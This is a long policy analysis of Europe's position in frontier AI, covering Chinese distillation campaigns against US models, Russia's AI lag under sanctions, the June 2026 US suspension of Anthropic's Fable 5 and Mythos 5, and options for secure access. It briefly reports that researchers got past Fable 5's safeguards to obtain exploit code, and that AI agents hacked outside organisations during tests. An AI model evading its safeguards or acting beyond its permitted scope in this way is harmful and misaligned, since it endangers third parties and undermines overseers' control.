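In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, no more than a busy customer might have. Anthropic also accused Alibaba in June. On 8 September, the US National Security Agency and other agencies accused six Chinese companies of model distillation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model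 Distillation* (2026). ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that a single Alibaba campaign involved 151 million exchanges. At the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling models, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

The accusers have commercial reasons to blame their rivals' success on copying. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes an industry expert who calls distillation a common technique and the allegations an attempt to hold China back. Distillation is common, but that doesn't explain the fraudulent accounts.

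None of the disclosures shows how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A rough calculation suggests that it can't replace ordinary training. If each of the 151 million answers had 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text), they would total 151 billion tokens, about 1 per cent of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model in 2024. But the answers could be very useful in the last stage of training, when a model learns to reason and use tools from a smaller number of good examples. At $25 per million tokens, they would cost less than $4 million. So distillation probably helps Chinese developers follow closely, but chips still limit how far they can go on their own.

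EU law offers little protection. Copyright protects works by human authors, so it probably doesn't apply to a model's answers. The trade secrets directive allows people to study a product they obtained lawfully, unless a contract forbids it. An American developer could sue over a broken contract, but it would have to collect the damages from a company in China.

Developers can block suspicious accounts, check customers' identities and hide the model's reasoning steps. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) points out that developers can do much less about conversations that Chinese companies buy from third parties. It also reports that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

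Stricter defences would also burden European customers. Identity checks reduce privacy, and hiding a model's reasoning makes its mistakes harder to trace. Developers can limit the loss of privacy by checking only heavily used accounts, although a campaign spread over thousands of accounts would partly escape the checks. Europe is supposed to help prevent distillation, but the Chinese open-weight models that serve as its fallback may owe some of their quality to it. Fully effective defences might therefore make that fallback worse.

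### Can Europe publish its models and protect them too?

European policy favours open-weight models, and the Frontier AI Grand Challenge requires them. In a single paper, ECFR asks the EU to reserve a substantial part of the gigafactories' capacity for training open-source models and to protect lithography from industrial espionage. Chinese developers can legally download the weights of a published model for free, so critics see little point in guarding data centres against theft.

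For now, China learns little from downloading a European model, because several Chinese companies already publish better models than Mistral's. Lithography is different because Europe is far ahead and a stolen design could save China years.

That reply no longer holds if a European open-weight model reaches the frontier, because China could then download it too. The EU could avoid this by publishing weights only once a comparable open-weight model exists, and until then offering the model as an online service or giving copies to trusted partners. At the current lag of open-weight models, the wait would be about four months. The Grand Challenge has no such exception, so the EU would have to change the challenge's terms before the winning consortium came close to the frontier.

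## Can sanctions keep Russia behind?

Russia is very unlikely to develop AGI first, with or without further sanctions. Its main developer estimates that the country is about a year behind the best American models, and it lacks money, electricity and specialists as well as chips. Sanctions have made the chip shortage much worse, but they do little to stop Russia from downloading Chinese models that are good enough for cyberattacks and surveillance.

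### How far behind are Russian models?

Two companies dominate Russian AI. The state-controlled bank Sber makes GigaChat, and the internet company Yandex makes YandexGPT and the assistant Alice. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) cites tests by the newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe, which found that GigaChat was the only major Russian model not built on Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family. Yandex says in its documentation that it starts training from Qwen's weights because this is about ten times faster than starting from random ones. GigaChat's developers admit that DeepSeek V3 inspired their design.

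The usual figures for Russia's lag are claims by Sber. Its chief executive, German Gref, said in September 2026 that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and that he feared the lag would persist, according to the radio station Govorit Moskva. In October, Anton Frolov, who runs Sber's work on generative AI, gave the same figure and put the lag behind the top American models at about 12 months, the state broadcaster Vesti reported. The two figures are consistent, because Chinese models trail American ones by four to eight months.

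Sber's own tests give some support to the six-month figure. Its model card for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, the newest version, reports an average of 60.1 points on 15 tests, against 61.0 for DeepSeek V3.2, from December 2025. But several of the tests are in Russian, which favours Sber, and the comparison leaves out models that reason before they answer. On Terminal-Bench 2, where a model has to complete tasks on a computer's command line, GigaChat scored 13.5 and DeepSeek 29.2.

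GigaChat also solved 42.6 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. Nvidia's technical report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists seven open-weight models that solved 71 to 76 per cent. Different test software may explain part of the gap. Even so, Russia is probably more than six months behind China in the kind of work that could speed up AI research.

President Putin said in June that only three countries, including Russia, could develop their own AI models, according to a news report carried by Euronext. Yandex's reliance on Qwen casts doubt on this claim. Russian customers are also turning to foreign models. On Yandex's cloud platform, the company's own models processed 54 per cent of the text in the first half of 2026 and Chinese models 35 per cent, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026).

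### Money, power and people

Yandex and Sber built their largest supercomputers with Nvidia V100 and A100 chips before the main sanctions. The most powerful has dropped out of the world's top 100, and Russian factories can mass-produce only 90-to-180-nanometre chips, according to Huxiu.

All Russian companies together have $1.5–2.5 billion to spend on AI hardware, according to bne IntelliNews, while Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta plan capital spending of at least $635 billion in 2026. At $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the Russian budget would buy 37,500 to 62,500 chips. The EU requires a single large gigafactory to have the equivalent of 40,000 H100s in its first phase. So even if all sanctions ended, Russia would have to spend far more to compete at the frontier.

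If Russia's share of compute matches its share of this spending, the earlier method of converting compute into months puts it more than two years behind. That exaggerates the gap, because the American total includes buildings and equipment unrelated to AI. Russia has also caught up partly by copying Chinese model weights and designs, which cost it almost nothing.

Electricity is scarce too. Utilities around Moscow, where most Russian AI developers are based, are refusing to connect new data centres. Estimates of the capacity of all Russian data centres, not just those for AI, range from 1.2 to 2.6 gigawatts. One American campus, xAI's near Memphis, already runs at 1.3 gigawatts.

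The state has not made up for these shortages. Russia spent 0.94 per cent of GDP on research and development in 2023, compared with 2.6 per cent in China, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*. A law in force since September 2026 promises state support for Russian AI developers. In November Putin proposed extending the national AI strategy to 2036, the newspaper Izvestia reported.

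Many specialists have left Russia. The digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT workers had gone abroad that year and not returned, roughly a tenth of the staff of Russian IT companies. Yandex's founder now runs Nebius, a Dutch-based company with a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing power.

In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, the economist Kiselev (2026) blames Russia's lag on weak property rights and courts more than on sanctions. He argues that countries where a small circle holds all the power stagnate technologically. China is an obvious counterexample. His argument is more convincing as an explanation of why successful Russian founders build their companies abroad. Sber's managers blame the lack of chips, but they could hardly blame the Russian state in public.

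### What EU sanctions cover

The EU's main technology measures against Russia work in different ways, and each leaves a gap.

| Measure | What it does | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Export ban (since 2022) | Stops EU companies from selling Russia advanced chips and other dual-use goods | Most AI chips never pass through the EU |
| Services ban (since 2025) | Stops EU companies from selling AI and high-performance computing services to Russian organisations | Does not bind Chinese providers |
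| Listings | Restrict or ban business with named companies, including intermediaries in third countries | A new company can take over the trade |
| "No Russia" clause (since 2024) | Makes EU exporters of sensitive goods forbid re-export to Russia in their contracts | Hard to enforce after the first resale |
| Anti-circumvention tool (since 2023) | Bans the export of certain goods to a whole country | Used only once |

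The "no Russia" clause must include a penalty or another remedy for a breach, and an exporter that learns of a breach has to tell the authorities. Sales to close partners such as the United States and Japan are exempt. A dealer in Dubai who signs the clause can still sell to a second dealer who hasn't signed it.

The EU has expanded its sanctions listings quickly. Its April package added 60 organisations that support Russia's military industry or help it evade sanctions, including 28 in China, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and Thailand (European Commission, *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia*, 2026). In October the EU listed almost 1,600 more people and organisations in Russia's military industry and its supply chains (EEAS, *EU adopts its largest-ever package of sanctions listings*). A listing can change behaviour. In November the EU removed one organisation that had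 promised not to trade sensitive goods with Russia (The Brussels Times, *Russia’s military suppliers face stricter EU trade restrictions, one entity delisted*, 2026).

The anti-circumvention tool is the most drastic measure, because it also blocks sales to honest buyers in the target country. The EU created it in June 2023 and first used it in April 2026, when it banned exports of radios and computer-controlled machine tools to Kyrgyzstan (Ropes & Gray's *The EU's 20th Sanctions Package Against Russia*). Trade data had shown a surge in sensitive goods passing through Kyrgyzstan to Russia. These goods help Russia make drones and missiles, but the ban does not cover AI chips.

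### How many chips still get through?

Many advanced AI chips reached Russia in 2024. Bloomberg reported in October that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 Dell servers containing such chips, worth about $300 million, to Russia between April and August. Each server holds eight chips, so this route alone delivered about 8,900, more than twice as many as Mistral later used to train Large 4. India does not apply the Western sanctions.

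Russia now seems to be getting far fewer AI servers. Imports through unofficial intermediaries fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe. At eight chips per server, 50 servers would hold 400 chips. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Russia's imports of graphics processors and other AI chips were 84 per cent lower in 2024 than before the war, but that count left out some shipments through third countries. The Indian servers show that such omissions can be large, so the newer figures may also be too low.

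Sber certainly uses some restricted chips. When it submitted an earlier GigaChat model to a Russian benchmark in March 2026, it listed 32 Nvidia H100s (MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026)). The US has banned sales of the H100 to Russia since 2022, so Sber either obtained the chips through intermediaries or rented them abroad. Thirty-two H100s are enough to run a large model but far too few to train one.

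The intermediaries' mark-up is harder to establish. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* says that buying through intermediaries makes Russian data centres more expensive and less reliable, but gives no percentage. The declared price of the Indian shipments was about $34,000 per chip, including the server. That contains no obvious mark-up, though it would not include commissions paid separately. Prices have probably risen since, because supply has shrunk so much. If intermediaries now add 50 per cent to the price, Russian companies get a third fewer chips for the same money.

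American law and Nvidia's own checks probably contributed more to the fall than the EU did. According to bne IntelliNews, Nvidia can now use network delays to tell which country a chip is in, and can block chips used in Russia.

### What China could change

Chinese chips are Russia's best hope of getting more compute. Gref said during Putin's visit to China in May 2026 that he hoped to run GigaChat on them, Reuters reported. But ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba are competing for Huawei's newest chips, and Russian buyers could wait for years.

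The Chinese government could shorten the wait by letting Russia have some of Huawei's AI chips. Huawei made 200,000 in 2025, and five per cent of them would be 10,000, more than Russia got through the Indian route. But China's own developers badly need these chips, and Huawei's are weaker than Nvidia's. So even a generous supply would probably only return Russia to roughly where it was in 2024.

Russia can't easily make chips of its own design in China either. According to The Russia Program, Chinese factories have been unwilling to produce them for fear of American sanctions. The Russian chip designer Baikal does not expect to launch its AI chips until about 2029 or 2030. Russia could avoid importing hardware by renting computing power from Chinese cloud companies. EU law can't stop those companies from offering it, but China's chip shortage also limits how much they can supply.

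Downloadable models have helped Russia most, and using them required no agreement between Moscow and Beijing. The Moscow Times (2025) described Chinese developers early that year as largely uninterested in the Russian market, but Russian companies used their models anyway. China is considering restricting the release of its strongest models, which would force Russian developers to ask for access or fall further behind. Russia also uses Western models, such as OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, which handles 7.5 per cent of the text on Yandex's platform.

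The Russia Program argues that isolating Russia completely would be a mistake, because it would push the country into China's technological orbit and the United States would lose its remaining influence there. It recommends giving civilian developers in Russia access to American open-weight models. This might spread American technical standards, but it would not restore the leverage the United States had in 2022, when it could cut off software and services.

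### Harm without frontier AI

An intelligence service can use the best model it can obtain and run, whichever country made it, so Russia is much closer to the frontier in cyberattacks than GigaChat is. UK AISI found recent Chinese models four to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity, and Russian hackers can use any of them whose weights are public.

Russia doesn't need many chips to run a large AI model. A trillion-parameter model takes up roughly 1,000 gigabytes and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two ordinary eight-chip servers are enough to run it. Even a few dozen smuggled servers a year could support a large hacking operation.

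Surveillance needs even less. OCCRP's *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* describes a chatbot that would let officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, search news reports and personal data. Its answers could include someone's phone number and licence plate. The FSB planned to start with 30 users and perhaps expand to 400.

A drone that recognises targets by itself needs a small chip that works without a connection to a data centre. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said it had found an Nvidia Jetson module in one such Russian drone. The modules are made for civilian robots, cost a few hundred dollars and are sold in large numbers, so they are much harder to control than AI servers. The ban on selling machine tools to Kyrgyzstan may therefore do more to limit Russian drone production than another rule on data-centre chips.

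### What could more sanctions achieve?

If only dozens of servers still reach Russia each year, even a perfect ban on AI chips would reduce its supply only slightly. Preventing a return to the thousands that arrived in 2024 is more important, and that mostly requires enforcement. The EU could add new intermediaries to its sanctions list faster and share the serial numbers of suspicious servers with customs officers in transit countries.

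New listings still need every government's agreement. Vetoes by Hungary and Slovakia had held up the April package since February, according to Fergana's *EU Hits Kyrgyzstan With First-Ever Anti-Circumvention Sanctions in 20th Russia Package*. A smuggler can easily set up a new company in two months. Euronews' *EU goes after Russia's banks, soldiers and athletes in new sanctions package* (2026) reports that the headline targets of the package the Commission proposed in November are banks, cryptocurrency, oil refineries, soldiers and athletes.

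A veto could also end existing measures, because the EU's economic sanctions expire unless all governments renew them, normally every six months. American law would still keep Nvidia's chips from Russia, so the greater loss would be the controls on European machine tools and electronics for weapons.

The EU could extend the anti-circumvention tool to servers and to other transit countries, but Kyrgyzstan was an easy first target because it buys little from Europe. Using the tool against India would strain the new trade agreement, and China could retaliate by withholding rare earths. The benefit would be small, because most of the servers come from American companies and Asian factories. Transit countries are more likely to cooperate if the EU asks for something narrow, such as checks on a few types of server, and offers to lift restrictions on local companies that comply.

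Europe could also weaken Russian AI by hiring more of the people who build it. An engineer who moves from Sber to Mistral slows down a Russian developer and helps a European one, whereas an export ban can only do the first. Member states issue their own long-term work visas, so one government could start without waiting for the other 26. Each applicant would need a security check, since a former ASML engineer convicted in 2025 had passed chip technology to Russia.

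## Can Europe count on American frontier AI?

Europe can normally buy American AI models like any other customer, but nothing guarantees that it can keep using them. In June 2026 the US government barred all foreigners from two of the strongest models for 18 days, and European protests had no visible effect. Better contracts and a second American supplier would protect Europe if a company decided to withdraw access. To protect itself against another US ban, Europe would need copies of the models on machines that Europeans control, and the US government would first have to approve the delivery of those copies.

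### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and said it could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security flaws. At first, only members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies and agencies, could use it to repair their own software. The Next Web reports that Mythos found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws in its first month. Some were in systems that European banks and governments rely on daily, yet no European institution could see the findings. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access too.

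The pressure seemed to work. On 1 June, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic would let ENISA join Glasswing. Eight days later the company released a newer model in two versions. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing members, and Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, went on general sale.

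The US directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

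The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could do the same, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but if its tests were right, the ban denied allies an ability that they could still get from China.

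On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the ban on Mythos 5. The organisations that regained access were all American. The same day, OpenAI announced that it would limit the initial release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, as the government had requested. The department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

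In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions. He also wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

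The suspension did Europe little harm because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Hardly any bank or hospital could have come to depend on it, and most could go back to Opus 4.8. American customers lost the model too, which probably made the US government more willing to settle. A future ban might cover a model that Europeans had used for a year, and it might exempt Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) already advises companies to consider controls on the nationality of their AI users. Once such checks are routine, the US government can shut out foreigners with little effect on American voters.

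### A letter to one company

The directive was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The letter takes effect at once because the department doesn't have to publish a general rule first. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the two legal grounds. A 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Export regulations also allow a letter when there is an unacceptable risk that goods or technology will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

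Both grounds were open to challenge. The department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, its export agency had advised that using software over the internet is not an export, because the customer receives no technology. Congress was considering a bill to give the agency power over remote access, which suggests that the agency lacked that power. The letter also covered all foreigners, although the rule on military intelligence applies only to particular countries.

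An American customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive annulled. Even a strong case would have done little to help Europeans in June, because a company that receives such a directive must comply before contesting it. Anthropic disagreed with the directive but complied the same day. Washington has remained willing to restrict remote access, and in November it began requiring licences for renting American chips to Chinese companies over the internet.

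### How Europe responded

The Commission complained in careful language. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star, 2026, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*). None of Washington's conditions for lifting the ban concerned Europe.

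In its July action plan, the Commission promised a "blueprint for structured access" by the end of 2026. The Record reports that the blueprint will set criteria for giving public authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security companies and researchers access to models with strong cyber abilities. It will also set out what the EU should do if a company or government withdraws a model. The Commission is also considering joint purchasing. The plan has no legal force, so it can't oblige an American company to supply anyone.

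ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, just over 100 days after Anthropic promised it. The directive was in force for only 18 of those days, so most of the delay had other causes. The US government may still have contributed, because Anthropic said on 30 June that it was coordinating with the government on access for international partners. OpenAI gave ENISA GPT-6 Astra only about a week after releasing it on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have, as Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* noted.

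### American chips and clouds

Finnish MEP Aura Salla told Euronews (2026) readers in July that "our dependency is not primarily about AI models" but about the infrastructure underneath. The Commission's figures support her. Three non-EU companies hold more than 70 per cent of the European cloud market, and EU providers' share fell from about 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent. If Washington ordered American cloud companies to stop serving Europe, many businesses would lose their email, databases and websites along with their AI. Such an order would also do enormous damage to the American companies, so it is much less likely than another ban on a single model.

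Europe also depends on American chips. In a joint statement on trade in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion (€35 billion) worth of American AI chips, enough for a million chips at $40,000 each. That sum is more than the whole gigafactory plan would cost and about 17 times the public money committed to the plan so far.

The EU has no budget for such a purchase and can't order companies to make it, so the figure is closer to a forecast than a binding commitment. The United States said only that it would try to ease chip exports once Europe had adopted security requirements in line with its own, so Europe has no right to the chips it said it would buy.

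The Commission signed its letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to follow up on the trade deal. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, the letters should give the gigafactory consortia "seamless access" to hardware. They could help a European buyer get its order filled when chips are scarce, but none of the three companies can deliver if Washington refuses a licence.

The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, warns that Europe could also become dependent without any pressure. Its report, summarised in The Innovator's *Beware of Geeks Bearing Gifts*, describes American data centres, partnerships and offers of model access as possible Trojan horses. A ministry that accepts a cheap AI service trains its staff on it and adapts its software to it. If moving to another supplier would then cost €10 million, the current one can raise the ministry's bill by almost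 that much before switching would save money. Widely used models also improve through feedback from their users, so each new European customer can help the American developer stay ahead of European rivals. The report also criticises "sovereignty washing", or selling American-controlled services in Europe as sovereign.

Refusing such offers can also do harm. ENISA needed Mythos because the model was finding flaws in European systems, and no European developer had anything similar. Accepting an offer does less harm if Europe can manage without it later, and Nick Moës, who runs The Future Society, mainly proposes ways to make that possible. He wants Europe to examine foreign ownership of data centres as carefully as it does foreign ownership of power grids, negotiate AI contracts as a group and prepare backups with other countries. His example of the Canadian company Cohere, which bought the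 German developer Aleph Alpha in April, is less convincing, because the purchase may have brought technology to Germany but also moved control of a European developer abroad.

### Five ways to secure access

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* makes access to frontier AI the first of its three pillars, ahead of economic strength and safety. Its contributors wrote it between May and September 2026, during the dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Industry experts could comment on drafts but had no vote or veto, which matters because companies that sell models would gain from a strategy built on buying them. The strategy's target of 15 per cent of world compute also matters for access, because Europe needs data centres to host foreign models on a large scale.

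The main designs for guaranteed access protect against different things.

| Design | Protection if the company withdraws | Protection if Washington forbids access | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Little | Some, while both sides honour it | US and European governments |
| Supply contract | Strong | Little | The developer and its customers |
| Copy under European control | Strong, for that version | Strong, for that version | The developer, the US government and a European operator |
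| Trusted-partner scheme | Some | Some, for listed organisations | Chiefly the US government |
| Second supplier | Strong | None if it is American | Customers alone |

A treaty could exempt European users from licences and require notice before any suspension. There is a precedent in defence, where since 2024 the United States has let Britain and Australia receive many military goods without individual licences. But the US Senate must approve a formal treaty by a two-thirds majority, and a future president can abandon a less formal agreement. Either kind of agreement would almost certainly contain an exception for national security, which was the reason Washington gave in June. The notice period would be the most useful clause, because with 30 days' warning a hospital could test a replacement before losing its model.

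Supply contracts can fix prices, set penalties for late delivery and forbid a company from favouring customers in its home country. But they normally excuse a supplier when the law prevents it from delivering, so they would not have helped in June. A contract could, however, require the developer to keep its previous model running in Europe for a year or two after each new release. The June directive did not apply to Opus 4.8, so European customers who had kept it as a backup lost little.

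Hosting a model in Europe does not secure access to it if the American developer still runs it. The June letter covered exports, re-exports and transfers within a country, so it applied to servers in Frankfurt as well as Virginia. A European operator with a complete copy of the weights could keep the model running whatever the developer did. Washington would then have to threaten the operator, which is harder than sending a letter to an American developer.

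The copy would be hard to get. The US government would have to license the delivery, and the developer would reasonably fear theft. A leak to China would shorten the democracies' lead. Without updates, the copy would also fall behind newer models.

A limited version might be acceptable to both sides. The developer could leave a sealed copy of its model in a secure European data centre, and a few public authorities could open it if access ended. Running a trillion-parameter model for them would take only two eight-chip servers. Supplying the whole economy would be far harder. A finished large gigafactory could run about 6,000 copies of such a model. If each copy answered 100 requests at once, the gigafactory could serve about 600,000 people at a time, compared with an EU workforce of about 200 million.

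A trusted-partner scheme would be quicker to set up, because Washington already used one on 26 June. European agencies, banks and grid operators could join the list if they vetted their staff and recorded how they used the model. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that governments discussed such a scheme at the G7 summit in June. It warns that the idea will increase fears of a cybersecurity gap between countries with and without access. A similar gap would exist within Europe, since most companies would never make the list. Washington could also remove members as easily as it had added them.

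OpenAI is the obvious second supplier. *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* (LaCasse) reports that the company was already in talks with the Commission in May, and *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber before it got Mythos 5. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each American company has a 10 per cent chance of withdrawing its best model from Europe in a given year, and Washington has a 5 per cent chance of blocking them all. Europe's chance of being cut off is 14.5 per cent with one supplier and about 6 per cent with two, but even ten suppliers can't bring it below 5 per cent, because Washington could still block them all. In late June, Washington was restricting Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time. Only a European model or a downloaded open-weight one would protect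 Europe against such a block.

### What could Europe threaten?

Europe could obtain any of these designs more easily if Washington or the companies wanted something from it. The Tony Blair Institute thinks Europe's market and advanced manufacturing already give it many bargaining chips, while Negele and colleagues find only limited leverage in AI. A threat is useful if Europe would plausibly carry it out and the American response would not hurt Europe more.

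European investment in the United States is Europe's weakest source of leverage. In the 2025 trade statement, the EU said European companies were expected to invest another $600 billion there by 2028. The Commission can't stop those investments, and if European funds sold American AI shares in protest, other investors would buy them. European governments have more control over American investment in Europe. They could give a data centre a scarce grid connection only if its owner guaranteed to keep serving European customers. That threat is believable because national authorities grant the permits, but a company could build elsewhere, and it couldn't promise to keep serving Europeans if Washington ordered it to stop.

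The EU's market of 450 million people is more valuable to American companies, but banning their models would cut Europeans off from the AI they want to secure. The EU could restrict other American services instead. A 2023 law against economic coercion allows it to restrict foreign companies' services and their access to public contracts. But the law applies when another government uses trade measures to force a change of policy, and the June directive contained no demands on Europe. Washington could also respond with tariffs, which would hurt the EU because it sells the United States more goods than it buys. ECFR says Trump has already used the threat of conditions on chip exports to make the EU weaken its digital rules.

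Public purchasing is a more credible way for the EU to use its market. The draft Cloud and AI Development Act has four tiers for admitting providers to public contracts, according to REVERA's *European Commission Presents Cybersecurity and AI Action Plan*. The EU could reserve the higher tiers for services that a foreign government can't switch off overnight. American companies would then have a commercial reason to accept a sealed copy or a European operator. The US government also has a reason to listen. Its AI Action Plan warns that countries will turn to America's rivals if America doesn't meet their demand for AI, and European companies already run Chinese models.

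Since 2 August, the AI Act has allowed the Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of annual turnover and order them to withdraw a model. In October, its AI Office requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked into outside organisations during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents, but the office considered them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Formal investigations could begin in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission says only that it is assessing the replies.

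The EU can credibly threaten a fine, but the companies could afford to pay it. If their combined revenue stayed at its current rate of $100 billion a year, fines of 3 per cent would total $3 billion, or €2.6 billion. OpenAI raised 40 times that in a single funding round. The case could also fail in court, because the Act exempts research and lawyers doubt that it covers models that escaped during testing. The AI Office began enforcement with 36 people, who face two of the best-funded companies in the world.

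Enforcement would do little for access even if the Commission won. The AI Act can get regulators a model to test, but it doesn't give a hospital the right to use one. It also covers only models that companies offer in the EU, so it doesn't cover a model that Washington keeps out. The Commission couldn't easily trade a lenient decision for better access either, because that would support the American complaint that Europe's technology rules are really a trade weapon, and the Commission would have to explain why it had overlooked a safety failure. Washington could respond to a large fine with tariffs or chip restrictions, and the companies could release their new models later in Europe.

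ASML is Europe's strongest asset, with 79 per cent of the world lithography market, but the threat to withhold its machines from America's chip suppliers is hard to believe. Most of the damage would fall first on the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, and it would come too slowly. At ASML's 2025 rate of sales, an embargo as long as the June ban would have delayed two or three EUV machines, and chipmakers would have kept using the ones they had. Washington could also halt EUV production by stopping deliveries from ASML's American laser division, which would leave Europe short of AI chips as well.

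Europe could more credibly offer to keep its lithography controls on China in return for access to American models and chips. The Netherlands would need compensation for ASML's lost sales, and other governments would have to share the cost. If Congress passes the MATCH Act, the United States could impose much of what it wants by law, and Europe would have less to offer.

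## What can the EU do with Canada, the UK, Japan, South Korea and other partners?

The EU and its partners outside the United States make most of what goes into an advanced AI chip, but they depend on American companies for chip designs and frontier models. Working together could give them better research, their own tests of foreign models and more bargaining power with the US government, but it would not put them ahead in AGI. Most of their agreements on AI are non-binding, and the largest group on AI supply chains, Pax Silica, is an American initiative.

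### What each partner brings

| Partner | Main contribution | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Leading researchers, UK AISI, the chip designer Arm | Google owns DeepMind, and Japan's SoftBank owns most of Arm |
| Canada | Leading researchers, the developer Cohere, hydropower, gas and uranium | No power cable to Europe |
| Japan | Chip materials, coating and inspection machines | Needs Chinese rare earths |
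| South Korea | About four fifths of the fast memory in AI chips | Large memory factories in China |
| Taiwan | Roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced processors | China claims it, and no EU state recognises it |
| Norway | Surplus hydropower and gas | Neighbours already use the surplus |

Japan could disrupt chip production faster than the Netherlands could. Japanese companies make about 90 per cent of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive film on a silicon wafer, and Tokyo Electron makes most of the machines that apply it. ASML's lithography machines can't print a chip without photoresist, which keeps for only months. If the Netherlands stopped exporting lithography machines, factories could still use the ones they already own.

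In 2024 Norway exported about 18 terawatt-hours more electricity than it imported, enough to run 2 gigawatts of data centres all year. The seven planned gigafactories need about half of that. But data centre operators would have to outbid the buyers in neighbouring countries who now use this electricity, or wait for new power stations. Canada can export fuel, and The Brussels Times' *Canada–EU pact targets resilience in supply chains, digital trade and LNG* (2026) reports that energy is part of the new pact. But European developers would have to put their computers in Canada to use its hydropower.

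### What is missing without the United States

A group without the United States would not include Nvidia. It would also lack Synopsys and Cadence, which dominate chip-design software, and the American toolmakers whose machines work alongside ASML's in every advanced chip factory. The partners could try to design their own AI chips, but Washington could use its rule on foreign-made products to stop TSMC from manufacturing them.

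The group would be short of compute too. Even if it included every country except the US and China, it would have 11 per cent of the world's measured AI supercomputer performance, about a seventh of the American share. The earlier method of converting compute into months would put such a group 9 to 14 months behind the US, compared with 12 to 20 for the EU alone. This gain depends on every country putting all its chips into one project.

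The partners have no better model to offer Europe either, since Mistral Large 4 already leads outside the United States and China.

### Existing research and computing ties

The most expensive tie is association with Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Associated countries pay into the programme so that their universities and companies can compete for its grants. Britain rejoined in January 2024 and pays about €2.4 billion a year. Canada and South Korea have joined only the part that funds joint projects on industry and social problems, including projects on AI, and Japan finished negotiating similar terms in December 2025. The Commission can still exclude participants from outside the EU from calls for proposals on sensitive technologies. The programme ends in 2027, so every partner needs a new agreement.

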